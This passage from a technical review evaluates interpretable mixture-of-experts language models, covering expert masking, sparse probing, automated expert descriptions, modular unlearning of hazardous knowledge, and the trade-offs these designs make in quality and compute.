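Monet's accuracy also had little room to fall, because it started only about ten points above the 25% expected from guessing. Masking removed about a quarter of that margin on average. Accuracy in mathematics fell from 25.3% to 22.2%, but this can't show a loss of mathematical knowledge, because the score before masking was already about what guessing would give. Chemistry fell from 29.6% to 24.1% and lost its whole margin over chance, while history kept about 85% of its margin despite having the most experts masked.

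The comparisons with other models are weaker than they look in the table. Reconstruction error from running Gemma 2 through its autoencoders lowered its accuracy by 3.9 points before the researchers suppressed any feature. Suppression then lowered accuracy by only another 0.3 points in the target subject and 0.1 elsewhere. Suppressing these particular features therefore did almost nothing, so the result doesn't show that suppressing features damages unrelated knowledge.

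In OLMoE, no expert passed the two-to-one rule for any subject, which Park and colleagues take as a sign that its experts are polysemantic. They masked the most activated expert for each subject instead, a choice that may have caused some of the damage to other subjects. In *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026) point out that choosing experts only by their use on target text tends to pick experts that are active on everything.

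An average of 6% of the dense model's neurons counted as specialists in each subject, compared with 2.2% of Monet's experts, so the researchers suppressed a larger share of the dense model. If they applied the same rule to both models, 6% for each of 14 subjects would make 84% of the dense model's neurons specialists. The rule is a poor measure of monosemanticity because it finds more specialists among ordinary neurons than among Monet's experts.

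### Six programming languages

The results for programming languages are much stronger. Park and colleagues applied the same two-to-one rule to a version of Monet trained on code. The model wrote short functions from descriptions, and a program ran each function against a set of tests. The score, pass@100, is the estimated share of problems for which at least one of 100 attempts passes.

| Language | Experts masked | Score before | Score after | Average change in the other five |
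|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 57,162 | 31.6% | 1.1% | −1.1 points |
| C++ | 64,619 | 27.4% | 12.2% | −1.8 points |
| Java | 81,945 | 28.7% | 8.4% | −1.8 points |
| JavaScript | 175,082 | 30.4% | 21.3% | −1.4 points |
| Lua | 48,621 | 17.0% | 1.2% | −0.6 points |
| PHP | 53,336 | 28.2% | 1.6% | −1.1 points |

Masking 3.6% of the experts removed nearly all of the model's ability to write working Python and left the other languages almost intact. The largest side effect came from masking the Java experts, which lowered the Python score by 5.3 points.

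JavaScript lost only 9.1 points, although it had by far the most experts masked, possibly because it shares much of its syntax with Java and C++, the two languages with the next smallest relative losses. Experts that handle shared syntax would fail the two-to-one rule and stay in the model. The masked experts may handle things these short problems don't need, such as code for web pages.

The published examples suggest that the masked model has lost the ability to continue in Python. When prompted to complete a Python function that returns the length of a string, it writes a C-style main function. It answers another problem with a shell script that starts a web server, and a third with a copyright notice. Without the ability to continue in Python, it fails every problem, whatever knowledge of strings or sorting it retains. This may also explain why the losses are so much larger than on MMLU,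 which tests factual knowledge and allows guessing.

### Toxic language

In the third experiment, Park and colleagues looked for experts whose routing scores rise with the toxicity of the text. They calculated the correlation between the two for each expert and masked every expert above a cut-off. Then they gave the model about 1,200 difficult prompts, sampled 25 continuations of each, and had an automatic service rate their toxicity from 0 to 1. Expected maximum toxicity is the rating of the worst continuation, averaged over prompts. These are the results for toxic prompts:

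| Correlation cut-off | Experts masked | Expected maximum toxicity | Prompts with a toxic continuation | Average benchmark accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no masking | none | 0.795 | 92.6% | 0.478 |
| 0.2 | 1.0% | 0.767 | 90.9% | 0.479 |
| 0.1 | 4.1% | 0.657 | 76.8% | 0.478 |
| 0.05 | 14.4% | 0.552 | 56.4% | 0.467 |

Masking 4.1% of the experts made the model noticeably less toxic without lowering its average accuracy on eight benchmarks. Masking 14.4% reduced toxicity further but lowered accuracy by about one point, and the model still produced at least one toxic continuation for more than half of the toxic prompts.

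On a second set of prompts, scored by a different rating model, masking experts again reduced toxicity but lowered accuracy more. Masking 15% of the experts cut the toxicity score from 0.642 to 0.430, while average accuracy fell from 0.478 to 0.455. Accuracy fell further on some tests, including a drop of 4.8 points on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the sensible ending to a passage.

The cut-offs are low. A correlation of 0.1 means an expert's routing score accounts for 1% of the variation in toxicity, so many of the masked experts must have other uses. Even among the examples with correlations above 0.3, some experts respond to text that isn't toxic. One activates on "damn", often in harmless phrases such as "damn good". Another, which Park and colleagues label "Disease", is most active on claims that a product prevents illness.

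Neither this experiment nor the one on programming languages included another model or a control with randomly chosen experts. The control matters most for toxicity, because a damaged model can become less toxic by making less sense. Given a rude order to build something, the model with the strictest masking continues with "some airplanes and let us test them in practice!" The rating service measures only toxicity, and the benchmarks don't measure whether the continuations are coherent.

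### Groups and single experts

The Monet paper claims that single experts are monosemantic, but these experiments mask tens of thousands at a time. If each biology expert handled an arbitrary mix of photosynthesis, bones and viruses, masking all of them would still lower biology scores and leave law scores alone. The test therefore can't distinguish such experts from ones that carry a single concept. It does give evidence against experts that mix biology with law, at least among those the rule selects.

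Removing one expert at a time worked in the image models of *Multilinear Mixture of Experts*, where some classes depended heavily on a single expert. But a single Monet expert probably contributes too little for its removal to noticeably change an exam score. Even the experts shown as examples receive at most about a tenth of a layer's routing weight, and only on the tokens that activate them most.

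A more sensitive test would measure the model's prediction loss token by token. Researchers could mask the "Bayesian" expert and check whether the model gets worse only at predicting what follows "Bay" in statistical text. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, took this measurement for larger parts of a model, each trained on one subject. When they switched off a part, the loss rose mainly on a small number of tokens specific to its subject.

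### Editing one pair

Each Monet expert is a pair of halves that are shared with other experts. Masking some pairs but not others requires writing out the full table of routing scores for every token, and Monet is efficient because it normally doesn't have to do this.

For a text of 2,000 tokens, each router's table contains about 524 million scores, compared with 16 million weights in the normal form. This extra memory is the main drawback, because building and applying the table in the horizontal version adds only about 6 million multiplications per token in each layer to the usual 34 million.

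For a single expert there is in principle a shortcut. The horizontal version is linear after the activation function, so one can run the layer as usual and subtract that expert's contribution:

$$\text{output without }E_{ij}=\mathrm{MoE}(x)-\Big(\sum_h g^1_{hi}\,g^2_{hj}\Big)E_{ij}(x)$$

Adding a multiple of *E_ij(x)* instead would strengthen the expert without strengthening the other pairs that share its halves. But it may do little on text that doesn't suit the expert, because neurons that don't match the token return zero. For example, the chemistry expert might add almost nothing to a cooking text that an engineer wanted to steer towards chemistry. Park and colleagues tested only removal, so their results don't show whether Monet's experts are useful for steering.

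Masking also deletes no weights, because other experts use both halves of a masked pair. A half could be deleted only if all 512 of its pairs were masked. A company that published the weights would have to publish the list of masked experts with them, and any user could ignore the list.

### Suppressed and removed knowledge

A model that stops giving correct answers may still contain the knowledge behind them. Researchers can check by briefly training the altered model on the missing subject. If it regains the ability much faster than a model that never learned the subject could acquire it, the knowledge was still there. Park and colleagues didn't run this test, but two later projects ran related ones on models with parts designed to be removable.

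Roland and colleagues add a small feed-forward module to each layer for every sensitive subject. The label on each batch of training text, rather than a router, determines which module runs and learns. The shared part of the model learns from only some of the sensitive batches. After training, a developer can switch off any module.

One way to judge removal is to compare the result with a model trained without the sensitive text. Such a model can still have some ability in the subject, because general language skills carry over. In one test on children's stories, a model trained without a topic predicted stories on it as well as an ordinary model 65% of the way through training. The model with that topic's module switched off matched an ordinary model at 61%. Monet's masking results have no such baseline, so it is unclear how far its scores should fall.

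The researchers also trained models with 800 million parameters on subjects that included virology and cybersecurity, then fine-tuned them on about half a million tokens from a removed subject. Recovering the subject was about as hard in the modular model as in one that had never been trained on it. A model trained on every subject and then put through a standard unlearning procedure regained most of what it had lost. Roland and colleagues caution that an adversary with more data could partly restore even a subject that was missing from training.

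Jin and colleagues start from large mixtures of experts that already contain hazardous knowledge. They add eight experts to each layer, copied from those that the router uses more for hazardous text than for general text. They train the new experts only on hazardous text and the old ones only on general text, with two extra losses that steer each kind of text to the right group. They then delete the new experts and apply a light version of an existing unlearning method to the remaining model.

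The finished version of Qwen3.5 scored 80.8% on a multiple-choice test of hazardous biology with the new experts and 32.4% without them, where guessing gives 25%. General MMLU accuracy fell by 2.9 points. In another model, Intern-S2, deleting the new experts lowered the biology score from 79.4% to 64.3%, while deleting the same number of random old experts, a control that Monet's experiments lack, left it at 78.9%.

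In the same control, Intern-S2 still scored 64.3% on hazardous biology, so most of that knowledge remained. The score fell to 29.6% only after the unlearning step. Part of the large gap in Qwen3.5 may have the same cause, since the new experts also let hazardous text bypass the old experts that unlearning had damaged.

When Jin and colleagues trained Qwen3.5 further on 250 million tokens of general instructions, its hazardous biology score rose from 32.4% to 42.8%. With the best rival method, the score rose from 44.1% to 78.3%. But they kept the removable experts in place during this training and deleted them afterwards, so the result applies to a developer who trains a model further before publishing it, not to someone who downloads the reduced version and retrains it.

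*EMO* reports the reverse experiment, which keeps a subject's experts and discards the rest. With a quarter of its experts, the model lost about 1 percentage point on questions in the chosen subject, while an ordinary mixture of experts lost about 10. This shows that the chosen experts are enough for the subject, but not that the model would lose the subject without them, since the other experts might hold the same knowledge. *EMO* suggests switching off groups of experts for spam or biomedical knowledge but doesn't test this.

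Removing an expert also removes some related knowledge, even when the expert was built to be removed. Jin and colleagues' models lost accuracy on MMLU after the removal of hazardous biology, and 57% to 75% of that loss came from ten biology and health subjects that make up only 15% of the questions. Roland and colleagues expect any method to face this limit, because it may be impossible to separate two abilities that rely on much of the same knowledge.

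## Do ordinary mixture-of-experts models become interpretable without redesign?

Companies already build large mixtures of experts for efficiency, and newer ones tend to run a smaller share of their experts on each token. In *The Expert Strikes Back* (ICML 2026), Herbst, Wermter and Lee argue that sparse routing alone makes a model's parts readable. If so, designs such as Monet and MoE-X add little. They conclude in the paper's lay summary that the trend towards fewer active experts is making AI more transparent. Their evidence is better for neurons than for whole experts, which other researchers still find polysemantic.

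### Detecting a concept with one neuron

Herbst and colleagues use k-sparse probing, which measures how well a few neurons can detect a concept. They collect tokens that have some property, such as being in a subscript in a LaTeX formula, and tokens that don't. They compare each neuron's average activation on the two groups, keep the *k* neurons with the largest differences, and train a simple classifier on those neurons alone.

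Suppose neuron A averages 2.0 on subscripts and 0.1 on other tokens, neuron B averages 0.9 and 0.4, and neuron C averages 1.5 on both. With *k* = 1 the classifier uses only A, and with *k* = 2 it uses A and B. If A alone gives an F1 score of 0.95, the layer has a neuron that detects subscripts. If one neuron gives 0.70 and the classifier needs 32 to reach 0.95, the information is spread over many neurons.

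Herbst and colleagues probed six dense models and six mixtures of experts for 58 concepts: 16 parts of speech, 12 elements of LaTeX, 20 elements of program code and 10 surface features, such as containing a digit. For each concept, they tried every layer, and every expert in the mixtures, and kept the best result.

The mixtures of experts did better than the dense models, and their lead was largest at *k* = 1. A single neuron in an expert often detected a concept almost perfectly, while for some concepts the dense models had no single neuron that worked well as a detector. Total size doesn't explain the difference, because OLMoE beat a dense model from the same family that has about as many parameters and uses all of them for every token.

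The lead also grew as routing became sparser. Mixtral, which runs two of its eight experts, scored noticeably lower than Qwen3-30B-A3B, which runs eight of 128. This fits what Chaudhari and colleagues had seen in toy models. But Mixtral may be a special case. *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* (Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick, 2026) suggests that its experts specialise little because its developers probably upcycled it from a dense model.

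### How the probe favours experts

The comparison gives sparse models several advantages unrelated to how clean their neurons are. Herbst and colleagues start with 5,000 tokens per concept, half of which have the property. They test a dense layer on all kinds of tokens, but an expert only on those the router sends to it, which may not be evenly split. If an expert receives 90 subscripts and 10 other tokens, a classifier that labels every token a subscript gets an F1 of 0.95 without using any neuron. The paper's description of the method doesn't mention rebalancing the two groups after routing.

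Searching for the best expert adds to the problem. Qwen3-30B-A3B has 48 layers of 128 experts, or 6,144 in total. Each expert receives about 310 of the 5,000 tokens on average, and a quarter of those, about 80, are left for testing. The highest of 6,144 scores, each based on about 80 tokens, will partly reflect luck. Mixtral has only 256 experts, with about 310 test tokens each, and a dense model has a few dozen layers, with 1,250 test tokens each. The advantage from luck therefore grows with sparsity, as the measured gap does.

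A fairer comparison would score an expert's neurons on all 5,000 tokens and count their activations as zero wherever the router did not select the expert. Yang and colleagues treated MoE-X's neurons this way in their chess test. One could also test the dense model's neurons on the small subsets of tokens that the experts received.

Even a perfect probe score doesn't prove that a neuron is monosemantic. Suppose a neuron fires on every academic citation and also on all Korean text. If the test data has 2,500 tokens with citations and 2,500 without, and 1% of those without are Korean, the neuron makes 2,500 correct detections and 25 false alarms, so its F1 is above 0.99. The probe shows that a neuron detects a concept, but hardly tests what else the neuron responds to. Herbst and colleagues don't claim that experts are entirely monosemantic.

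### Describing whole experts

Herbst and colleagues then turn from neurons to whole experts. They argue that an expert should perform a recognisable task if most of its neurons represent a single concept each and it receives only a related set of tokens. To identify that task, they rank text by the size of the expert's contribution, which is the routing score multiplied by the length of the expert's output vector. The routing score alone would not be enough, because a selected expert can still output a vector close to zero.

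Herbst and colleagues used an explainer and a scorer model to describe experts, much as Yang and colleagues did for MoE-X's neurons. They covered every expert in eight layers of OLMoE, which has 64 experts per layer, and in three layers each of two other models. For each expert, they took the 40 passages where it contributed most. The explainer read 20 of these, along with the tokens that the expert's output makes more likely, and wrote a description. The scorer then judged which passages fit the description, using ten of the remaining passages mixed with ten from other experts in the same layer. Most descriptions had an F1 score above 0.8.

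The clearest case is an expert in OLMoE's layer 15 that closes brackets in LaTeX formulas. Its description scored a perfect 1.0. Another expert promotes terms from role-playing games, such as "raid" and "spell", and one in Qwen3 responds to the names of Iranian provinces, counties and districts. A few work on whole subjects, such as patents and legal citations. Herbst and colleagues conclude that experts mostly carry out fine-grained tasks, rather than specializing in a subject or simply detecting tokens.

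A high score doesn't guarantee a correct description. The description "Proper names and locations from non-Western cultures" scored 0.88, but the researchers looked more closely and found that the expert responds to letter sequences such as "iy" and "awa". A low score can mean that an expert has several roles. One description mentioned only common abbreviations because 11 of the 20 passages contained "i.e.", but the expert also completed words such as "Answers" and "jungle" and was active in file paths and web addresses.

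In a second check, a language model wrote new sentences from the descriptions alone. Each sentence had a trigger word and a target word that the described expert should promote. In "the elephant in the room", the trigger is the second "the" and the target is "room". The researchers tested 30 random OLMoE experts on 20 sentences each and ranked all 64 experts in the layer by how much they raised the target's score. In most cases the described expert ranked first or elsewhere in the top eight.

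Ranking in the top eight means little, because OLMoE runs only eight experts per token, so any selected expert that raises the target's score at all will rank there. On sentences written for other experts, the router left the tested expert out 80% of the time, but picking eight of the 64 experts at random would leave it out 87.5% of the time. The 80% figure is useful only in contrast with the results on matching sentences, for which the router consistently selected the expert. The test also measures only an expert's direct contribution to the next word, not how much worse the model performs without that expert.

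### Tasks or subjects

To test for fine-grained tasks without relying on descriptions, Herbst and colleagues sorted OLMoE's vocabulary into clusters of similar tokens, from 10 large clusters to 5,000 small ones. They compared each expert's mix of clusters with the average for its layer, on a scale from 0 (the same mix) to 1 (no overlap).

| The LaTeX bracket expert | 10 clusters | 5,000 clusters |
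|---|---|---|
| Tokens it receives | 0.012 | 0.065 |
| Tokens it promotes | 0.049 | 0.349 |

The expert receives nearly the same mix of tokens as the rest of its layer but promotes only a narrow set, so its specialisation is much easier to see in its output than in its routing. Many experts in late layers follow this pattern. Their output scores are far higher for small clusters than for large ones, which Herbst and colleagues take as evidence against experts specialising in broad subjects.

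That step is weaker. Smaller clusters reveal more differences for almost any expert, including one devoted to a broad subject. The large clusters also don't correspond to subjects. One of the ten clusters contains word stems such as "analys" and "correl", and one of the 50 contains three-digit numbers. A biology expert might promote tokens from several clusters and get a low score at this level too.

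### A stricter test of the same descriptions

Lasy and colleagues ran the same description method on OLMoE and gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, but scored the results differently. They drew test passages from any text routed to an expert, instead of passages where its contribution was largest. Only 15% of the passages were positive, and the scorer had to find a specific match in context rather than a rough one. Average scores were 0.305 for OLMoE and 0.383 for gpt-oss-20b. In OLMoE, 19% of the descriptions scored exactly zero.

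These figures aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones because F1 depends on the share of passages that are positive. A scorer that always answers yes gets 0.67 when half the passages are positive, but only 0.26 when 15% are. Even so, 0.305 is barely better than that lower baseline, and a list of the 100 tokens most often sent to each expert did better, at 0.342.

Lasy and colleagues got higher scores, 0.602 and 0.492, by assuming that each expert has several unrelated roles. They used a sparse autoencoder to find the features that best predict when the router selects an expert, then had a language model combine those features into one description. One description includes both C++ preprocessor directives and "spices and herbs".

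They also measured how varied these features are by sorting descriptions of them into about 50 clusters and counting how many clusters an expert's 20 most predictive features fell into. The average was 10.8 in OLMoE and 11.3 in gpt-oss-20b. Random assignment would give about 16.6, so the experts have some coherence, but far less than an expert with one subject, whose features would be expected to fall into a single cluster. That standard is somewhat strict, since features about medicine alone could fall into several of the 50 clusters.

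The count could also miss a single operation used across subjects. An expert that closes brackets in formulas, code and citations performs one operation, but its features might fall into three clusters. Lasy and colleagues leave open whether routers group tokens by subject or by the processing they need. However, C++ directives and spices have no obvious operation in common.

### Following a token through several layers

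In *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths*, Ye, Yuan and Sharkey (2026) accept that single experts are polysemantic and propose interpreting the sequence of experts that a token passes through instead. They define a path as the list of the token's highest-scoring experts in consecutive layers. If a token's highest-scoring expert is number 5 in layer 8, number 20 in layer 9 and number 3 in layer 10, its path is (5, 20, 3).

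A path can be more specific than any expert on it. Suppose expert 5 in layer 8 handles names of spices and colons in times, while expert 20 in layer 9 handles football scores and colons in times. Only colons in times pass through both. Monet's pairs can narrow a concept similarly, but they combine two halves within a layer.

Real colons behave somewhat like this. The researchers traced 500 colons through the 48 layers of Qwen3-30B-A3B. Some were in times such as 09:30, some came before lists, and some declared a variable's type in Python code. The three groups took visibly different routes. In gpt-oss-20b, tokens with the same path through layers 8 to 16 often shared a meaning across languages. The English word "overseas" shared one path with two Chinese words for it, and "cholesterol" and "sugar" shared another with the Spanish word for fat.

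To explain this, Ye, Yuan and Sharkey divide each token vector into a part that affects routing and a part that doesn't. For example, a router with weight vectors (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) gives the token (3, 1, 5) raw scores of 3 and 1. The part that affects routing is (3, 1, 0). The other part is (0, 0, 5), and changing the 5 wouldn't change the scores. In gpt-oss-20b, a token vector has 2,880 numbers but a layer has 32 experts, so at most 32 independent directions can affect routing.

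They then sorted tokens into 32 clusters per layer, using the routing part, the other part or the whole vector, and grouped tokens that fell into the same clusters throughout layers 8 to 16. An automatic rater judged at least 95% of the groups interpretable in all three versions. Ten tokens from a group included an average of 4.3 distinct tokens with the routing part, 1.1 with the other part and 1.4 with the whole vector. Clustering by the routing part therefore grouped different words by their role, while the other two versions mostly grouped copies of the same word.

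These results don't establish that paths are more monosemantic than experts. Ye, Yuan and Sharkey cite earlier work for the claim that experts are polysemantic, but don't score single experts on the same test. They scored groups made by clustering vectors, and give examples rather than scores for actual paths. A more varied group also isn't necessarily more monosemantic, since a group that contains only copies of "overseas" is at least as easy to interpret as one that contains translations of it. A control with 32 random directions would show whether the routing part is special or just too small to tell similar words apart.

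Nine layers of 32 experts allow about 35 trillion paths, and the study used only about 10 million tokens, so grouping tokens by path is bound to produce many small, tidy groups. *Path-Constrained Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) reports that tokens in ordinary models concentrate on a small fraction of the possible paths, but with so many paths this would be true even if every token took a different one. A better test would measure the share of all tokens that travel on paths with a clear meaning. Paths are also awkward for editing a model, because masking an expert disrupts every path that goes through it.

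Wang and colleagues doubt that people can interpret routing patterns in detail. They took solutions to 30 competition math problems, written by language models, and ran them through three mixture-of-experts models. Solutions to the same problem by different writers shared about 60% of their most-used experts, about as much as solutions to different problems by the same writer. In its later layers, gpt-oss-20b used almost the same experts to read an exam question and a passage about Wimbledon, but the patterns diverged once it began writing its answer. Descriptions of experts based on web text may therefore not apply when a model is answering a question.

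### Where the disagreement comes from

*Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* offers a partial reconciliation. It measures how much each neuron contributes to the layer's output on text from a given domain, such as medicine or code, and selects the top 6.25%. Across six models, two samples from the same domain shared 58% to 74% of these neurons, while samples from different domains shared 15% to 24%. The neurons specific to a domain are concentrated in certain experts, but those experts also serve other domains. A router can therefore favour some experts for medicine even though none of them is dedicated to it.

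The studies also differ in what they count as a unit and a concept.

| Study | Unit | Kind of concept | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Expert Strikes Back* | neuron | simple token properties | best detector on routed tokens | one neuron is often enough |
| *The Expert Strikes Back* | expert | mostly operations | descriptions tested on the strongest examples | most have a recognisable task |
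| Lasy and colleagues | expert | autoencoder features | descriptions tested on any routed text | many unrelated roles |
| Ye, Yuan and Sharkey | path | role in context | examples, and variety within clusters | groups share a meaning |
| Park and colleagues | expert | academic subjects | twice the routing probability of any other subject | no specialists in OLMoE |

Park and colleagues found no subject specialists in OLMoE, but this is compatible with its having an expert for LaTeX brackets, because formulas occur in mathematics, physics and engineering. If the router selected this expert for 10% of tokens in mathematics and 9% in physics, the ratio would be only 1.1, far below the two to one that Park and colleagues require of a specialist. They would therefore reject the expert however precise its task was.

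The rule also excludes moderate preferences. In *Beyond Expert Boundaries*, each domain had a group of OLMoE experts, about 17% of the total, with unusually many neurons for that domain. The group's combined share of tokens was 13.5 percentage points higher in that domain than in others. If the group received 17% of the tokens in other domains, it received about 31% in that one, a ratio of 1.8.

The conflict between Herbst and colleagues and Lasy and colleagues is harder to resolve, because both describe whole experts and both tested OLMoE. Most likely, an expert's largest contributions follow a theme but most of its contributions don't. Qwen3-30B-A3B uses each expert for one token in 16 on average, and text about Iranian districts is far rarer than that. Even if routing is uneven, the expert labelled with that topic probably processes mostly other text. A test on all of an expert's tokens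 is more informative about what a model loses when the expert is removed.

### What would show that a special design helps

Herbst and colleagues probed twelve models, but not Monet or MoE-X. Their paper therefore suggests that ordinary experts have the properties these designs aim for, but can't show whether the designs have more of them. The chess comparison did include an ordinary mixture of experts, the Switch Transformer, which came close to MoE-X on coverage but not on reconstruction.

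A direct test would train a dense model, an ordinary mixture of experts, MoE-X and Monet on the same text for the same length of time, with the same total and active parameters where possible. None should start from upcycled weights unless all can. Researchers would then run the one-neuron probe on all tokens, counting idle neurons as zero, and check which other concepts each detector responds to. For Monet, they should also probe the routing scores of its pairs.

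The comparison should include ordinary models with different numbers of experts. MoE-X runs two of its eight experts, the same share as Mixtral, which had the least sparse routing of the mixtures that Herbst and colleagues tested. If their trend is right, using more and smaller experts might improve the neurons' interpretability as much as MoE-X's ReLU and special router do. MoE-X's changes would be shown to help if it still scored higher than an ordinary model with equally sparse routing, by more than scores vary between repeated training runs. Monet would have to score higher than an ordinary model with many small experts to show that pairing halves adds anything beyond what small experts already provide.

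## What do these designs cost in quality and compute?

How much quality and compute a readable design loses depends on the model it is compared with. Comparing it with a dense model shows how much accuracy it loses against the simplest alternative. The comparison with a standard mixture of experts matters more to companies that already use one. Monet and MoE-X both look best against an ordinary model that runs with sparse autoencoders inserted in it, but few people would use a model that way.

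How researchers match the models also matters, because a mixture of experts can have as many active parameters as a dense model and still need several times as much memory.

### Monet against dense models

Park and colleagues trained Monet and dense models with the Llama architecture, Meta's version of the transformer, on the same 100 billion tokens. These are their average accuracies on eight multiple-choice benchmarks, with no worked examples in the prompt (zero-shot) and with five (five-shot):

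| Parameters, Llama and Monet | Prompt | Llama | Monet, vertical | Monet, horizontal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.77 and 0.85 billion | zero-shot | 0.463 | 0.453 | 0.446 |
| 0.77 and 0.85 billion | five-shot | 0.492 | 0.485 | 0.466 |
| 1.3 and 1.4 billion | zero-shot | 0.484 | 0.478 | 0.463 |
| 1.3 and 1.4 billion | five-shot | 0.518 | 0.510 | 0.487 |
| 3.8 and 4.1 billion | zero-shot | 0.520 | 0.511 | 0.503 |
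| 3.8 and 4.1 billion | five-shot | 0.567 | 0.550 | 0.535 |

The vertical version trails Llama by 0.007, 0.008 and 0.017 in the five-shot tests, although it has slightly more parameters. Park and colleagues call this competitive, but making a model bigger also changes these scores only slightly. Nearly tripling Llama from 1.3 to 3.8 billion parameters adds only 0.049 to its five-shot average, on benchmarks where guessing would score about 0.32. By interpolation, a Llama model of about 2.6 billion parameters would match the largest vertical Monet, and one of about 1.1 billion would match the middle one. The horizontal version does worse. With 1.4 billion parameters, it scores no higher than the 770-million-parameter Llama model in either setting.

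Three sizes with one reported model each are too few to tell whether Monet falls further behind as it grows. The five-shot gap increases with size, but more than a third of the largest gap comes from a single benchmark, CommonsenseQA. The zero-shot gaps are 0.010, 0.006 and 0.009, with no clear trend.

### Monet's computation

Monet computes all its half-experts for every token, so it doesn't save compute the way a mixture of experts usually does, and its routers add work that a dense model doesn't have. Park and colleagues count 6,226 trillion operations for the 1.3-billion-parameter Llama model to process 2 million tokens. Monet needs 6,745 trillion, or 8% more, when four layers share a router. With a router in every layer, it needs 8,018 trillion, or 29% more than Llama, and its five-shot accuracy is 0.511 instead of 0.510.

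The routers account for most of the 8%. The middle model has six routers with 16.8 million weights each, and each weight takes one multiplication and one addition per token. Over 2 million tokens, that is about 400 trillion of the 520 trillion operations that make up the difference between Monet and Llama.

The vertical Monet needs about a quarter more computation than a dense model of equal accuracy at the middle size, and 40% to 60% more at the largest. These estimates account for both Monet's lower accuracy and its extra computation, and assume that computation grows in proportion to model size. They are rough because they are interpolated from a few benchmark averages.

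Better software could recover some of this by skipping the idle half-experts. If each of the eight heads independently picks 32 of the 512 bottom halves, a given half has a (15/16)⁸, or about 60%, chance of staying idle. Skipping would then save at most about 60% of the experts' computation. In practice it would save less, because chips work best on large blocks of numbers and each half-expert has only 16 neurons. OLMoE skips 56 of its 64 experts in every layer, and these are large enough to skip efficiently.

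Park and colleagues' table also includes OLMoE, allowing a rough comparison with a standard mixture of experts. After 100 billion tokens, OLMoE had a zero-shot average of 0.502. It uses 1.3 billion parameters per token, about as many as the middle-sized Llama and Monet, which scored 0.484 and 0.478. Monet scores higher than OLMoE only at 4.1 billion parameters, where it uses about three times as much computation per token. However, OLMoE needs more memory because it stores 6.9 billion parameters. The comparison may also understate OLMoE's quality, since its score at 100 billion tokens presumably comes from an early stage of a run that continued to 5 trillion.

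### MoE-X against GPT-2 and the Switch Transformer

Yang and colleagues trained MoE-X, GPT-2 and a Switch Transformer on web text, for the same number of steps and with the same batch size. They report perplexity, where lower is better, on four collections of text:

| Model | Active parameters | OpenWebText | LAMBADA | WikiText-103 | WikiText-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 124 million | 22.83 | 32.71 | 49.89 | 44.36 |
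| Switch small | 180 million | 18.36 | 27.63 | 45.22 | 38.90 |
| MoE-X small | 180 million | 19.42 | 28.11 | 43.80 | 42.58 |
| GPT-2 medium | 354 million | 17.19 | 24.31 | 37.87 | 35.70 |
| Switch medium | 555 million | 15.43 | 20.82 | 35.41 | 34.71 |
| MoE-X medium | 555 million | 14.78 | 21.34 | 35.01 | 35.16 |

MoE-X beats GPT-2 on every test, but it uses 45% more parameters per token at the small size and 57% more at the medium size. A dense model that much larger would also improve. Interpolating between the two GPT-2 models suggests that a dense model with 180 million parameters would reach about 20.6 on OpenWebText. That would account for roughly three-fifths of MoE-X small's improvement over GPT-2 small.

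The Switch Transformer is the better comparison because it has the same number of active parameters and experts as MoE-X. At the small size, MoE-X is worse on three of the four tests, including by 6% on OpenWebText and 9% on WikiText-2. At the medium size, each model is better on two. MoE-X's changes may therefore reduce quality in a small model and do so little or not at all in a larger one, but two sizes are weak evidence for that.

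At both model sizes, MoE-X beats the Switch Transformer on WikiText-103 but loses to it on WikiText-2. The two test sets use the same Wikipedia articles and differ mainly in which rare words they replace with a placeholder. Differences of a few percent may therefore depend more on such details than on the design.

Memory use is the larger drawback. Based on the dimensions Yang and colleagues give, MoE-X small stores about 520 million parameters and MoE-X medium about 1.8 billion, four to five times as many as the corresponding GPT-2 models. Any mixture with eight full-sized experts needs this extra memory, so a company that already uses one would not need more for MoE-X. The sparsity-aware router adds very little computation. Upcycling adds some because it requires training a dense model first, and much of MoE-X's reconstruction score in the chess experiments came from upcycling.

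In principle, MoE-X could also save computation by skipping the output weights of neurons whose activation is zero. In the chess model, only about 4% of the selected experts' neurons fire, so skipping the rest would remove almost half of the experts' multiplications. However, all the input weights would still be needed to determine which neurons fire, and chips handle such scattered zeros inefficiently.

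The chess models' prediction losses are little help in judging quality. They range only from 0.209 to 0.216, and the horizontal Monet does slightly better than the vertical one, the reverse of the result on language. Chess records may be too easy to predict for differences between the models to show.

### What inserted autoencoders cost

Both papers also report how much worse an ordinary model performs when autoencoder reconstructions replace the original activations passed to its later layers. Yang and colleagues did this at one layer of GPT-2 small, and perplexity on OpenWebText rose from 22.83 to 31.60. On the other three collections, perplexity rose by 11% to 17%.

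Park and colleagues tested Gemma 2 2B with published autoencoders of about 65,000 features each. The average zero-shot score fell from 0.571 to 0.473 with autoencoders for the feed-forward outputs, and to 0.337, barely above guessing, with autoencoders for the token vectors that pass from layer to layer. A fall that large suggests that they inserted autoencoders at many layers at once, so errors accumulated from one layer to the next.

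Someone who only wants to understand a model can avoid this loss of quality by running the original model, copying its activations to the autoencoder and reading the features there. The model keeps using its original activations, so its answers stay the same.

Even editing a feature doesn't require replacing the activations. Let *a* be the original activation vector, *f_i* the strength of feature *i* and *d_i* its direction. To remove the feature, one can subtract its contribution alone:

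$$a' = a - f_i\,d_i$$

Suppose the activations are (3, 2), and the autoencoder reconstructs them as 2.8 times (1, 0) plus 1.5 times (0, 1). Deleting the second feature from the reconstruction leaves (2.8, 0), which also changes the first number. Subtracting the feature from the original activations leaves (3, 0.5). Subtraction keeps the part that the autoencoder didn't reconstruct, and the activations stay the same if no feature is removed.

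Reconstruction error is still a weakness in the explanation, though not in the model's performance. If perplexity rises by 38% when a model has to rely on the features, the features leave out something the model uses. Yang and colleagues contrast this with MoE-X's "perfect fidelity", since reading its neurons requires no reconstruction. But the same is true of any model whose neurons are read directly, including GPT-2, so perfect fidelity is not evidence that the neurons explain anything.

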